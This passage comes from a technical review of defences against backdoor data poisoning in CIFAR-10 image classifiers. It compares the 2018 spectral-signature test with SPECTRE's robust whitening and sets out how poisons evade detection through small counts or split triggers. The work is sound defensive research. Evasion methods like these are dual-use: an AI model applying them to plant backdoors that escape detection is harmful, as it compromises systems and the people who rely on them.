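| Bird, first attack | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat, first attack | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
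| Cat, second attack | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bird, second attack | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

In nearly every case, one round of removal and retraining reduced the trigger's success rate to no more than the rate of ordinary misclassification. For example, the trigger still succeeded 8% of the time in one of the cat attacks, but a clean network makes the same mistake at about the same rate.

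The test missed more poisons when the backdoor was weaker. The full results cover 18 attacks with 250 poisons each. The test left at most one poison in 13 of the attacks and between 7 and 57 in the other five, all of which had success rates below 90% before removal. This pattern fits the view that training amplifies the trigger's signal.

In the first bird attack, the test missed 57 of 250 poisons, but the trigger worked on the retrained network only 2% of the time. Hayase and colleagues later found that a single-pixel attack stops working at around 64 poisons, so the test had probably left too few for the attack to work. Getting below that number is enough for the defender and easier than finding every poison. But Hayase and colleagues also found that the test failed on some 250-poison attacks that were weaker or split the poisons among several triggers.

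Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG, an older network design, using 500 poisons because 250 often failed to install the backdoor. The test missed at most 23 poisons in each of the 18 attacks, and in 15 of those attacks it missed at most 2.

Separation depended as much on the choice of direction as on the choice of representation. Projecting the representations onto the top singular vector clearly separated 500 poisons from 5,000 clean images, but the same projection failed on raw pixels. Projecting the representations onto a random vector did not separate the two groups well enough, and the lengths of the representations overlapped substantially.

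These results rely partly on information a defender wouldn't have. Tran and colleagues took their representations from the second-to-last residual unit because, on average, that layer removed the most poisons. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make that comparison, although the method also worked on many of the other late layers. The defender also has to guess the number of poisons, which was given to the method in the experiments.

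Conference reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues raised further doubts. One noticed that the paper says 250 poisoned images are enough for a successful attack, but later says they are not enough for its two illustrated examples. Both can be true, since success varies from attack to attack and the paper counted an attack as successful only if it worked at least about 90% of the time. Reviewers also objected that nobody had tried to design an attack to evade the test, and that all the results came from a single dataset.

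### A class made of cats and dogs

Two reviewers asked what would happen if a clean class already contained distinct groups. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this by merging the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one class, "pets", to increase the clean variance, and then adding poisoned cars labeled "pets".

The test removed every poison in all eight runs. The attacks succeeded on 90% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger before removal and on at most 0.3% afterwards. In the reverse attack, which labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most 6 poisons remained.

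The difference between cats and dogs could easily have determined the top direction instead of the attack. Two equally large groups whose means are a distance g apart add g²/4 to the variance along the line between those means. At a poison share of 4.8%, the poisons add only 0.045‖Δ‖² along the line between their mean and the clean mean. The cat-dog difference would therefore have added more variance than the attack if the cats and dogs had been more than about 0.43 times as far apart as the poisons were from the clean pets.

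It's not clear that the cats and dogs were anywhere near that far apart, however. Tran and colleagues do not report the variance of the merged class. Cats and dogs look fairly similar, and a network trained to give both the same label has no reason to keep their representations apart. After reading the reply to the reviews, one of the paper's reviewers made the related objection that dog breeds differ a lot but there is a spectrum between them, so a class with high variance need not contain separate groups. The experiment shows that the test can still work when a class has some extra variety, but a class with two clearly distinct clean groups would be a harder case.

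### Checking the lemma against measured shifts

For two attacks, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats, Tran and colleagues report how far the poisons moved the class mean, together with the largest singular values before and after the poisons were added. They do not compare these measurements with their lemma, but the numbers are nearly sufficient to do so. The comparison takes three assumptions:

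- There were 500 poisons among 5,500 images, so ε = 1/11.
- The singular values belong to the centred matrix of representations, as the paper's text says. (The caption says that they belong to the covariance matrix.)
- The clean and combined measurements come from the same trained network.

The class mean moves by εΔ, so ‖Δ‖ is 11 times the reported movement, which for birds is 6.194 × 11, or about 68. The largest clean variance is the square of the first singular value divided by the number of clean images, 1,194² / 5,000, or about 285, so σ is 16.9. The lemma requires ‖Δ‖ to be at least √(6 × 285 × 11), or about 137.

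| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the class mean | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Length of the mean shift, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Largest clean standard deviation, σ | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Length required by the lemma as printed | 137 | 117 |
| Length required with the constant 7.1 | 149 | 127 |

Both shifts are shorter than the lemma requires, and the bird shift is only half the required length. The test still worked, leaving at most 7 poisons in the bird class and at most 4 in the cat class across all the ResNet runs with 500 poisons. The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and the test can succeed with much shorter shifts.

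The assumption of 500 poisons has good support. With 250, the reported movement would imply a bird shift of 130, which would add a variance of 767 along its direction. That is impossible, because the largest variance in the whole class would be only 496. The cat figures rule out 250 in the same way. If the caption is right about the singular values and the text is wrong, 250 becomes possible, but σ² is then much larger and both shifts fall even further short of the length the lemma requires. The lemma's σ² must also cover the variance of the poisons, which the paper doesn't report. A larger poison variance would only raise the required length.

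The same measurements help explain why the test worked. With 500 poisons, the largest variance in the bird class rose from 285 to 473. If the poisons varied no more than the clean images did, the gap between the clean and poisoned means must account for at least 188 of the 473. That gap must then be at least 48 along the top singular vector, or 2.8 times σ. For cats, the corresponding gap is at least 73, or 5.1 times σ.

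Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful guarantee at these distances because it also covers distributions with much of their mass far from the mean. It requires 3.3 standard deviations to limit the tails to 1/11 of a group, while a Gaussian requires only 1.7. If both groups were Gaussian with standard deviation σ along v, removing 750 images would catch about three quarters of the poisons at a gap of 2.8σ and nearly all of them at 5.1σ. The cat results fit this estimate well. The bird results are better than the estimate, which suggests that the clean birds varied less than σ along the top singular vector or that the poisons were more tightly bunched.

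The Mahalanobis separation, M, can't be calculated from these results because it depends on the clean variance in every direction in which the poisons moved, and the paper reports only the three largest singular values. Those values imply only that M was at least about 4.0 for the birds and 5.6 for the cats.

### When half the class is poisoned

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) found that the test got worse as the poison share rose, even though more poisons make the top direction easier to find. Tamang stamped a 3 × 3 square on 500, 2,500 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and moved them all into one class, where they made up 9%, 33% or 50% of the examples. The test's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison outranks a randomly chosen clean image, fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, close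 to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time at the highest share.

Tamang does not explain the final collapse, but the factor (1−2ε) from the proof does. When half the class is poisoned, the class mean lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups. The two groups are then equally far from the mean on average, and squaring the projection removes the sign that would distinguish them. The scores are therefore almost useless even if the top singular vector is perfectly aligned with the shift.

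Part of the earlier decline comes from how the experiment combined classes. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its class, then compared images from all ten classes. The top-ranked images in the nine unpoisoned classes can therefore rank as high as the poisons, and the poisons' average rank must fall as their number grows. Even a perfect ranking within the target class would give an AUROC across all ten classes of only 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. Correcting for this gives an AUROC within the target class of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The test still worked well when a third of the class was poisoned but did little better than chance at one half.

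### Poisons, antlers and hats

The algorithm flags whichever examples lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, whether or not they are poisoned. In a clean class, these may just be unusual images. Tran and colleagues were optimistic that real attacks would still stand out. They wrote that the signatures are a barrier to designing backdoors, because an attacker would have to prevent training from creating them.

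Mądry and a different group of colleagues were more cautious in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023), arguing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They built a backdoor for a large image classifier by pasting hats on pictures of cats, without changing any labels. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers act as a natural backdoor in CIFAR-10. Adding antlers to another picture makes a network more likely to call it a deer, even though nobody has tampered with the training set.

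Khaddaj and colleagues list the 2018 test among the defences that assume poisoned and clean examples are separable in a network's representations. They write that such defences work against a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poisons that violate the assumption.

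## Split triggers on CIFAR-10: poisons outside the top direction

An attacker can get past the 2018 test without knowing much about it. The test scores examples along a single direction, so it misses poisons that add too little variance to determine that direction. Hayase and colleagues produced such attacks in two simple ways, by using fewer poisons and by dividing them into sub-groups with different triggers. They found most of these poisons by whitening the representations first. In these experiments, the Euclidean separation was too small for the test to work without whitening, but the Mahalanobis separation was large enough to reveal the poisons.

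### How the poisons lose the top direction

Poisons that make up a share ε of the data add ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along their shift Δ. With 5,000 clean images, reducing the number of poisons from 250 to 125 lowers ε(1−ε) from 0.045 to 0.024, so the added variance falls by nearly half if the shift keeps its length.

Dividing the poisons has a similar effect. In a split attack, each sub-group carries its own trigger during training, and the attacker combines the triggers at test time to strengthen the backdoor's response. Suppose that m equal sub-groups shift the representations by the same length L, in directions at right angles to one another. Each sub-group then adds

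(ε/m)(1 − ε/m)L²

to the variance along its own direction, which is about 1/m of what a single group would add. Take a class with clean variance 1 along the shifts and 100 along some other direction, as in the two-dimensional example. At a poison share of 5%, a single group must shift by about 46 to take over the top direction, while three sub-groups must each shift by about 78. Real sub-groups probably lose less than this, because they all consist of trucks and so have part of their shift in common.

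Splitting also weakens the signal after whitening, but the clean variance is then 1 instead of 100. If each of three sub-groups lies 6 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, it raises the variance along its direction from 1 to about 1.59. With 5,000 examples and 4,096 activations, the increase of 0.59 is below the BBP threshold of about 0.9, so it would be indistinguishable from chance variation. With only 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.14 and the increase is easy to detect.

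Hayase and colleagues plotted the representations from an attack with 250 poisons and two triggers. The poisons were indistinguishable from the clean images along the two directions of greatest variance. They were separate in the plane that best separates the two groups, but the representations varied less in that plane, so a search for high variance would miss it.

Hayase and colleagues also compared several possible scores for an attack with 125 poisons and three triggers. Projecting the raw representations onto their top singular vector did not separate the poisons from the clean images. After robust whitening, the corresponding projection did separate them, with values up to about 15 clean standard deviations. Whitening the images instead of the representations gave values only up to about 4, roughly where the most extreme of 5,000 Gaussian values would lie.

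### The SPECTRE pipeline

The defence, also called SPECTRE, starts with a network trained on the poisoned data, as the 2018 test does. For a suspected target class, the steps are:

1. Centre the representations and project them onto the top k singular vectors of the class, which leaves k numbers per image.
2. Estimate the clean mean and the clean covariance of these k numbers robustly.
3. Subtract the estimated mean and whiten with the estimated covariance.
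4. Score each example by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data vary most.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, by the same rule as in the 2018 test.

Step 1 projects the activations to fewer dimensions because the data are limited. A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate robustly from some 5,000 images, while one for 100 dimensions has 5,050. Step 2 uses an estimator with a guarantee for Gaussian data, which makes a large difference in practice. With the ordinary covariance of the class instead, the pipeline caught only 51 of 125 poisons in a single-pixel attack.

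With SPECTRE, the defender runs the procedure on every class but removes images only from the class with the highest average score. This identified the right class in every attack that had succeeded on more than a third of triggered test images. The 2018 test removes some images from every class, so on CIFAR-10 it discards ten times as many as SPECTRE.

### Raw and whitened detection compared

The main experiments put pictures of trucks into the "deer" class. "Success" in the table is the share of triggered test images that the network classified as deer. For split attacks, each of these images contains all the triggers at once.

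| Triggers | Poisons | Success, no defence | Removed by raw test | Success after raw test | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 81.7% | 237 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 125 | 10.6% | 0 | 13.9% | 118 | 0.0% |
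| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 0 | 36.7% | 241 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |

The raw test worked only in the first row. SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poisons in every row, and the backdoor then succeeded on at most 0.2% of triggered images. The raw test's failure in the second row fits Tran and colleagues' finding that their test missed more poisons when the backdoor was weaker.

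In five of the nine attacks, the raw test caught fewer poisons than random removal would have. Discarding 375 of 5,250 images at random would catch about 18 of 250 poisons, but the test caught 9 with two triggers and none with three. This is probably because the poisons vary less than real deer do along the top direction, so they sit close to the class mean and get low scores.

With 125 single-pixel poisons, the attack's success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after the raw test, which removed about 187 clean images and no poisons. Hayase and colleagues point to this removal of clean data, but it can't explain much of the increase, because it raised the poison share only from 2.44% to 2.53%. Chance differences between training runs are a better explanation. For these attacks, the experiments used one training run for each poisoned dataset and one retraining run for each defence, and success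 rates can vary widely between runs. In another attack with 125 poisons and three triggers, which labelled deer as cars, SPECTRE removed no poisons and a defence that clusters the representations removed four. The backdoor succeeded 34.6% of the time after SPECTRE and 82.2% after the clustering defence.

The number of poisons removed is therefore more informative than the success rate after retraining. For example, with 250 poisons and three triggers, the success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7% even though the raw test removed no poisons. The 36.7% may also be a misprint, since the full results list it both for one trigger alone and for all three together.

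A second group of attacks used a faint wave pattern across the whole picture as the trigger. The raw test failed on all of them. It removed only 19 of 500 poisons when the attacker used a single pattern, but 176 of 500 when the attacker divided them between two patterns, so splitting does not always weaken the raw signal. SPECTRE removed more than 98% of the poisons in each of the six attacks in the main comparison.

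In a third group, every poisoned picture did show a deer, so a person checking the labels would notice nothing wrong. The attacker had altered the pictures to make them harder to recognise, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger. In the two versions that used small pixel changes, the raw test removed all the poisons when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125. This resembles the abrupt change in the two-dimensional example. If halving the poisons lets another direction overtake theirs as the top direction, the test misses nearly all of them at once. SPECTRE removed every poison whether there were 250, 125 or 62.

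SPECTRE did less well when Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of classes. With a single trigger, it removed at least 118 of 125 poisons for every pair. With three triggers and 125 poisons, it removed fewer than half for five of the nine pairs. When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, SPECTRE removed only one poison, and the backdoor still succeeded on 66.8% of triggered images. The raw test did no better on these split attacks, removing at most 6 of 125 poisons.

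Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. If so, M is small there and no whitening can help. But the removal counts would be similar if M were large and the projection in step 1 had discarded the relevant direction, or if the covariance estimate were poor, so the counts alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

Later comparisons by other groups gave mixed results. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, found that SPECTRE caught at least 78% of the poisons in all eleven attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, but none in four of nine attacks on traffic-sign photographs. In one of those four, the raw test caught 98.7% of the poisons but also discarded a quarter of the clean images. In *ASSET* (2023), SPECTRE caught an average of 68% of the poisons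 over seven CIFAR-10 attacks and the raw test 52%, and both missed nearly all the poisons in two of the seven. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, and it caught an average of 86% on CIFAR-10 but about 66% on two datasets with more classes.

### The Euclidean condition that remains

SPECTRE relaxes the Euclidean condition without removing it. Step 1 ranks directions by the raw variance of the whole class, just as the 2018 test does, and whitening acts only on the directions that step 1 keeps. Suppose that Δ lies along an eigenvector of Σ where the clean variance is λ. The shift survives the projection only if fewer than k other directions have a clean variance above

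λ + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

The 2018 test has the same requirement with k = 1. Allowing the shift to rank 50th or 100th makes the requirement much weaker, but whether it is met still depends on the shift's Euclidean length and the number of poisons.

For a shift in a general direction, let U be the matrix whose k columns are the directions that step 1 keeps. The Mahalanobis separation that remains is M_k, where

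M_k² = (UᵀΔ)ᵀ(UᵀΣU)⁻¹(UᵀΔ).

M_k is the best separation among projections that use only the k directions, so it never exceeds M and can't fall as k grows. But step 1 discards the directions with the least variance, where a shift of a given length contributes most to M. So a class can have a very large M but a small M_k, which leaves little separation for SPECTRE to detect.

An invented example shows how the number of poisons affects the k that a defender needs. The jth largest clean variance is 100/j, and the poisons are shifted by 6 along the 200th axis, where the clean variance is 0.5. M is then about 8.5 however many poisons there are, so the groups are very well separated. With 250 poisons and 5,000 clean images, the total variance along the shift is 2.13, which ranks 47th, so the defender must keep at least 47 directions. With 125 poisons the shift ranks 74th, and with 31 it ranks 139th.

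Hayase and colleagues found a similar dependence in the real data. When an attack used only 31 poisons and two triggers, SPECTRE needed a k of at least about 85. This attack shows the effect but was no threat, because the backdoor succeeded on just 0.2% of test images even without a defence.

A large k causes a different problem. Adding directions never reduces the true separation, but it can make the estimated covariance less accurate. In one of the attacks with correctly labelled deer, using 500 poisons, SPECTRE worked when k was at most about 55 and could fail completely at 60. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the clean representations, which can have heavy tails in low-variance directions, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. A robust estimator designed for Gaussian data may then treat ordinary clean images as outliers or estimate their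 spread poorly, especially with only 5,000 examples.

No fixed k works for both attacks, because one needs a k of at least 85 and the other a k of at most 55. The next table gives the share of poisons removed over a range of attacks. "Best k" is the value that removes the most poisons in each attack, which a defender couldn't know.

| Choice of k | Average share removed | Lowest share removed |
|---|---|---|
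| 20 in every attack | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 in every attack | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Automatic choice | 98.2% | 87.1% |

To choose k automatically, the defender runs SPECTRE with each candidate value, computes the covariance of the examples that remain, whitens the whole class with it and records the average score. The defender then uses the k with the highest average. If SPECTRE has removed the poisons, the remaining covariance is close to the clean one, and the poisons stand out when the whole class is whitened. If it has removed clean images instead, the poisons still inflate the covariance and so look less unusual.

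Any group of examples far from the rest could raise the average this rule uses, including a cluster of unusual but unpoisoned photographs. The rule performed almost as well as the best k in these experiments, where the class contained poisons.

Hayase and colleagues also tried replacing the directions in step 1 with a robust estimate of the clean data's leading directions, but this did not improve the results. In principle it could make detection harder, because the variance that the poisons add would no longer help their direction rank in the top k.

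### Length or a single direction

After whitening, the defender still has to reduce each example's k numbers to one score. M can't be that score because it measures the distance between the means of two groups, and the score has to depend on an individual example's position. An obvious choice is the squared length of the example's whitened vector, which is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the estimated clean mean within the k directions.

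The trouble is that clean examples are also far from the mean when there are many dimensions. Each whitened coordinate of a clean example has variance one, so its squared length averages k. If the data are Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2k). Poisons with the same spread, but with a mean M away from the clean one, have an average squared length of k + M². They exceed the clean average by

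M²/√(2k)

clean standard deviations. For M = 6, this is 8.0 when k is 10, but only about 2.5 when k is 100. At k = 100, removing the 375 longest of 5,250 examples would catch only about 175 of 250 poisons. Projecting onto the direction of the whitened shift would preserve all 6 standard deviations, whatever the value of k, and catch practically every poison.

The squared length detects poisons even less well if they vary less than the clean examples. With M = 6 and k = 100, poisons whose variance is below about 0.64 in every whitened direction have a smaller average squared length than clean examples. A defender who removed the longest examples would then mostly discard clean ones, although a single projection could separate the groups almost perfectly.

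Relying on a single direction also has a weakness, because the defender must find that direction from variance. Real poisons may vary more than clean images in some directions, and this extra variance can turn the top singular vector of the whitened class away from the shift.

Hayase and colleagues compared the two scores and SPECTRE's quantum-entropy score on three pixel attacks. The quantum-entropy score is a compromise that counts every direction but gives more weight to those with high variance. The table gives the number of poisons each score missed.

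| Triggers | Poisons | Missed by squared length | Missed by single direction | Missed by the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 97 | 30 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

With 500 poisons and one trigger, the whitened poisons varied widely in many directions, so most of them were long and scoring by squared length caught nearly all. The top singular vector was 35.7 degrees from the line between the two means. Hayase and colleagues attribute the 118 poisons missed by projecting onto this vector to the misalignment, but a projection at that angle still preserves 81% of the distance between the means. The poisons' wide spread along the top direction probably also matters, since it would leave some of them near the clean mean even though their own mean is far from it.

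The attack with 62 poisons and three triggers had the opposite pattern. The poisons varied strongly in one direction and less than the clean images in most others. The top singular vector matched the direction that separates the poisons from the clean images, but the ordinary variation of clean images in all the other directions hid this separation in the squared length.

Yang and colleagues also found that length worked less well, using a method that relies on 30 known clean images per class instead of whitening. They subtract from each representation the closest blend of clean representations from the same class, then estimate a shift shared by many of the differences. Scoring the differences along this shift caught 99.7% of poisons on CIFAR-10, while scoring them by length caught 70.2%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 99.9% and 16.0%. The length score also flagged fewer clean images, so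 a looser threshold might have narrowed the gap somewhat. Yang and colleagues estimate the direction from a shift in the mean rather than from the greatest variance, which may make it less sensitive to the wide spread that distorted the single-direction score in the attack with 500 poisons.

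## Why the covariance must be estimated robustly

Whitening a poisoned class with its own covariance matrix, the easiest one to compute, makes PCA useless for detecting the poisons. The matrix is computed from the poisoned samples as well as the clean ones, so whitening with it sets the variance to one in every direction, and no direction stands out for PCA to identify.

### How much separation ordinary whitening hides

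Suppose that the clean and poisoned representations have the same covariance Σ, as in the two-dimensional example. The whole class then has covariance S = Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a change of this form, gives

S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − ε(1−ε) Σ⁻¹ΔΔᵀΣ⁻¹ / (1 + ε(1−ε)M²).

Multiplying by Δ on both sides gives the squared separation after ordinary whitening:

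ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ = M² − ε(1−ε)M⁴ / (1 + ε(1−ε)M²) = M² / (1 + ε(1−ε)M²).

As M grows, this approaches 1/(ε(1−ε)) but never reaches it, so the separation after ordinary whitening stays below a limit that depends only on the poison share, however far the attacker moves the poisons.

| Poison share | M = 3 | M = 6 | M = 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example in 5,000 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 70.7 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
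| 5% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A single outlier barely affects the covariance estimated from 5,000 examples, so its Mahalanobis distance remains large. A group of outliers in the same place increases the estimated variance in their direction, which reduces their own Mahalanobis distances and makes them harder to detect. This effect grows with the size of the group.

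Ordinary whitening removes the extra variance that would have revealed the poisoned direction, but it destroys no information, because the defender could reverse it. The direction S⁻¹Δ is parallel to Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹Δ. At ε = 0.05 and M = 6, ordinary whitening reduces the clean standard deviation along this direction from 1 to 0.61 and the gap from 6 to 3.6. The gap is still 6 clean standard deviations, so a defender who knew the direction would lose nothing.

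Scoring examples by their whitened length doesn't require a direction, but the smaller separation makes this score much weaker. With M = 6 and 100 directions, removing the 375 longest examples catches about 175 of 250 poisons after whitening with the clean covariance. After whitening with the ordinary covariance, it catches only about 60, and it would catch fewer than 100 even if the poisons were infinitely far away.

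### Masking in classical statistics

Outliers can distort the ordinary mean and covariance enough to hide themselves, an effect statisticians call masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) demonstrates it with measurements of malic acid and proline in 59 Italian wines. Mahalanobis distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance reveal three mild outliers, while distances based on robust estimates reveal eight. With all 13 constituents in the data, seven wines clearly stand out by robust distance, but the ordinary distances flag none of those seven.

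Robust distances have long been used in outlier detection. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) cites a 1990 example by Rousseeuw and van Zomeren.

The robust estimates for the wines come from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a method from 1984. It looks for the h examples, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant grows with the volume of the ellipsoid that describes the examples' spread, so a subset that includes distant outliers usually has a larger one. Checking every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the h examples closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats the calculation with those examples. The determinant can't increase between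 repetitions, but the process may stop at a subset that isn't the best, so the algorithm tries many random starts.

Any invertible linear change of the data leaves MCD's robust distances the same, so the arbitrary scale of a network's activations does not affect them. But MCD needs more examples as the number of activations grows. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per dimension, so 5,250 images would allow about 1,050 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 activations of the truck example. A random start is also less likely to contain no poisons in higher dimensions, because each start uses one more example than there are dimensions. At a poison share of 5%, a start contains no poisons 86% of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in 180 tries in 100 dimensions.

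MCD is also less accurate than the ordinary covariance when there are no outliers. With ten dimensions and h at half the data, its basic version estimates variances about as precisely as the ordinary covariance would from 20% of the examples. A second step, which adds back the examples that now look normal, raises this to 82%.

### A case where the raw test and ordinary whitening both fail

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, construct an example to show that SPECTRE's guarantee depends on robust estimation. (Federated learning trains a shared model on data that many clients keep to themselves, but the example doesn't depend on this.) The clean representations have mean zero and covariance

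Σ = σ²(I − (1−δ)uuᵀ),

where u is a unit vector and δ is a small positive number. Their variance is δσ² along u and σ² in every direction at right angles to u. All the poisons lie at the single point au, so the Euclidean separation is a, and M = a/(σ√δ).

The guarantee requires M to be at least c√log(1/ε), where the constant c depends on how thoroughly the defender wants to remove the poisons. Solving for δ gives

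δ ≤ a² / (c²σ² log(1/ε)).

The paper prints δ ≤ a/(c² log(1/ε)), which omits the square on a and the factor σ² in the denominator. The σ² matters because the argument next increases σ² until the top singular vector turns away from u. If δ stays fixed, increasing σ² also increases the clean variance along u. With a = 6 and δ = 0.01, for example, M is 6 when σ is 10 but 0.6 when σ is 100. The poisons would then be hard to find by any method based on their separation, so the example would not show whether robust estimation is needed.

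The argument works if δ shrinks as σ² grows, so that the clean variance along u stays the same. Let that variance be 1, with a = 6 and ε = 0.05, so that M stays at 6. The poisons have no spread, so the variance of the whole class along u is 0.95 + 0.0475 × 36 = 2.66. In every other direction it is 0.95σ². Once σ² exceeds 2.8, the top singular vector is perpendicular to u, and every poison projects onto the class mean. All the poisons then score zero, the lowest possible score. If the class has 5,000 examples, removing the 375 with the highest scores raises the poison share from 5% to 5.4%.

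After ordinary whitening, every direction has variance one. Wang and colleagues treat the top singular vector as a random direction and write that its inner product with u is at most 2/d with high probability, where d is the number of dimensions. That bound is too small, since the inner product of a random unit vector with u is typically about 1/√d, but the conclusion still holds. In 100 dimensions, a typical inner product of 0.1 puts the poisons about 0.35 standard deviations from the class mean. An example would have to lie nearly 1.8 standard deviations away to be among the 375 removed, so the defender again discards only clean examples.

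Whitening with the true clean covariance gives a variance of 2.66 along u and 0.95 in every other direction. The top singular vector is then u, and all the poisoned representations lie six clean standard deviations from the clean mean.

### How a robust estimator finds the poisons

SPECTRE uses an estimator that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. It starts from the contaminated covariance and repeatedly removes data that would be very unlikely in a Gaussian sample. As Hayase and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

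1. Split the examples into two halves, pair each example in one half with an example in the other, subtract, and divide by √2. For two clean examples, the result has mean zero and covariance Σ, so the defender doesn't need to know the clean mean yet.
2. Compute the covariance of these differences and whiten them with it. Discard any that are far too long for a Gaussian sample.
3. Search all quadratic functions of the whitened differences for the one whose variance most exceeds the value it would have if the differences were Gaussian.
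4. If the excess is small, return the current covariance. Otherwise, discard the differences for which this function has the most extreme values, and go back to step 2.
5. Whiten the original examples with the result and estimate their mean with a similar filter, which removes examples that lie too far out along directions with too much variance.

Step 3 works even though step 2 has set the variance to one in every direction. The variance of a quadratic function depends on the fourth powers of the data, and whitening with a contaminated covariance does not bring their averages to the Gaussian values. In the two-dimensional example with shift (0, 6), the kurtosis along the second axis is about 9. Taking differences lowers it to about 6, still twice the Gaussian value of 3. The square of the second coordinate therefore has about 2.5 times the variance it would have in Gaussian data, so the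 filter can find this axis and discard many of the differences that involve a poison.

Pairing increases the contaminated fraction, because one poisoned example contaminates any difference that includes it. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, nearly 10% of the differences are contaminated. However, if the clean data behave like a large Gaussian sample, each round of filtering brings the remaining set closer to a clean one.

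The error bound for the resulting estimate Σ̂ is

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖ ≤ C ε log(1/ε),

with probability at least 9/10. Here C is a constant, and the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound limits the relative error of the estimated variance in every direction, including directions with little clean variance. The corresponding error in the estimated mean is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε).

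At ε = 0.05, the term ε log(1/ε) in the robust estimate's error bound is 0.15. For the ordinary covariance, the norm of the error is ε(1−ε)M², where M is the distance of the poisons from the clean data. This is 1.7 at M = 6 and 19 at M = 20. An attacker can therefore distort the ordinary covariance without limit by moving the poisons further away, while the bound on the robust estimate does not depend on M.

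The bound assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and that the number of examples is at least of order d²/ε², times logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and the unknown constant, 100 directions with 5% poison would require 4 million examples. A CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000, enough for three directions, so the theorem does not explain SPECTRE's success on real images. A better algorithm may not help much. Hayase and colleagues cite an estimator that needs only on the order of d examples but takes exponential time, and a lower bound suggesting that no fast algorithm can work with substantially fewer than d².

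There is some direct evidence that the robust estimate was good enough in practice. For an attack with 500 poisons and three triggers, Hayase and colleagues plotted the representations after whitening with the true clean covariance and again after whitening with the robust estimate. The poisons were separable from the clean images in both plots.

### Removing robust estimation from SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE without whitening, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening to measure how much each step contributes. All three versions set the number of directions automatically and use the quantum-entropy score. The table shows the number of poisons removed in ten of the 18 attacks.

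| Attack | Poisons | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
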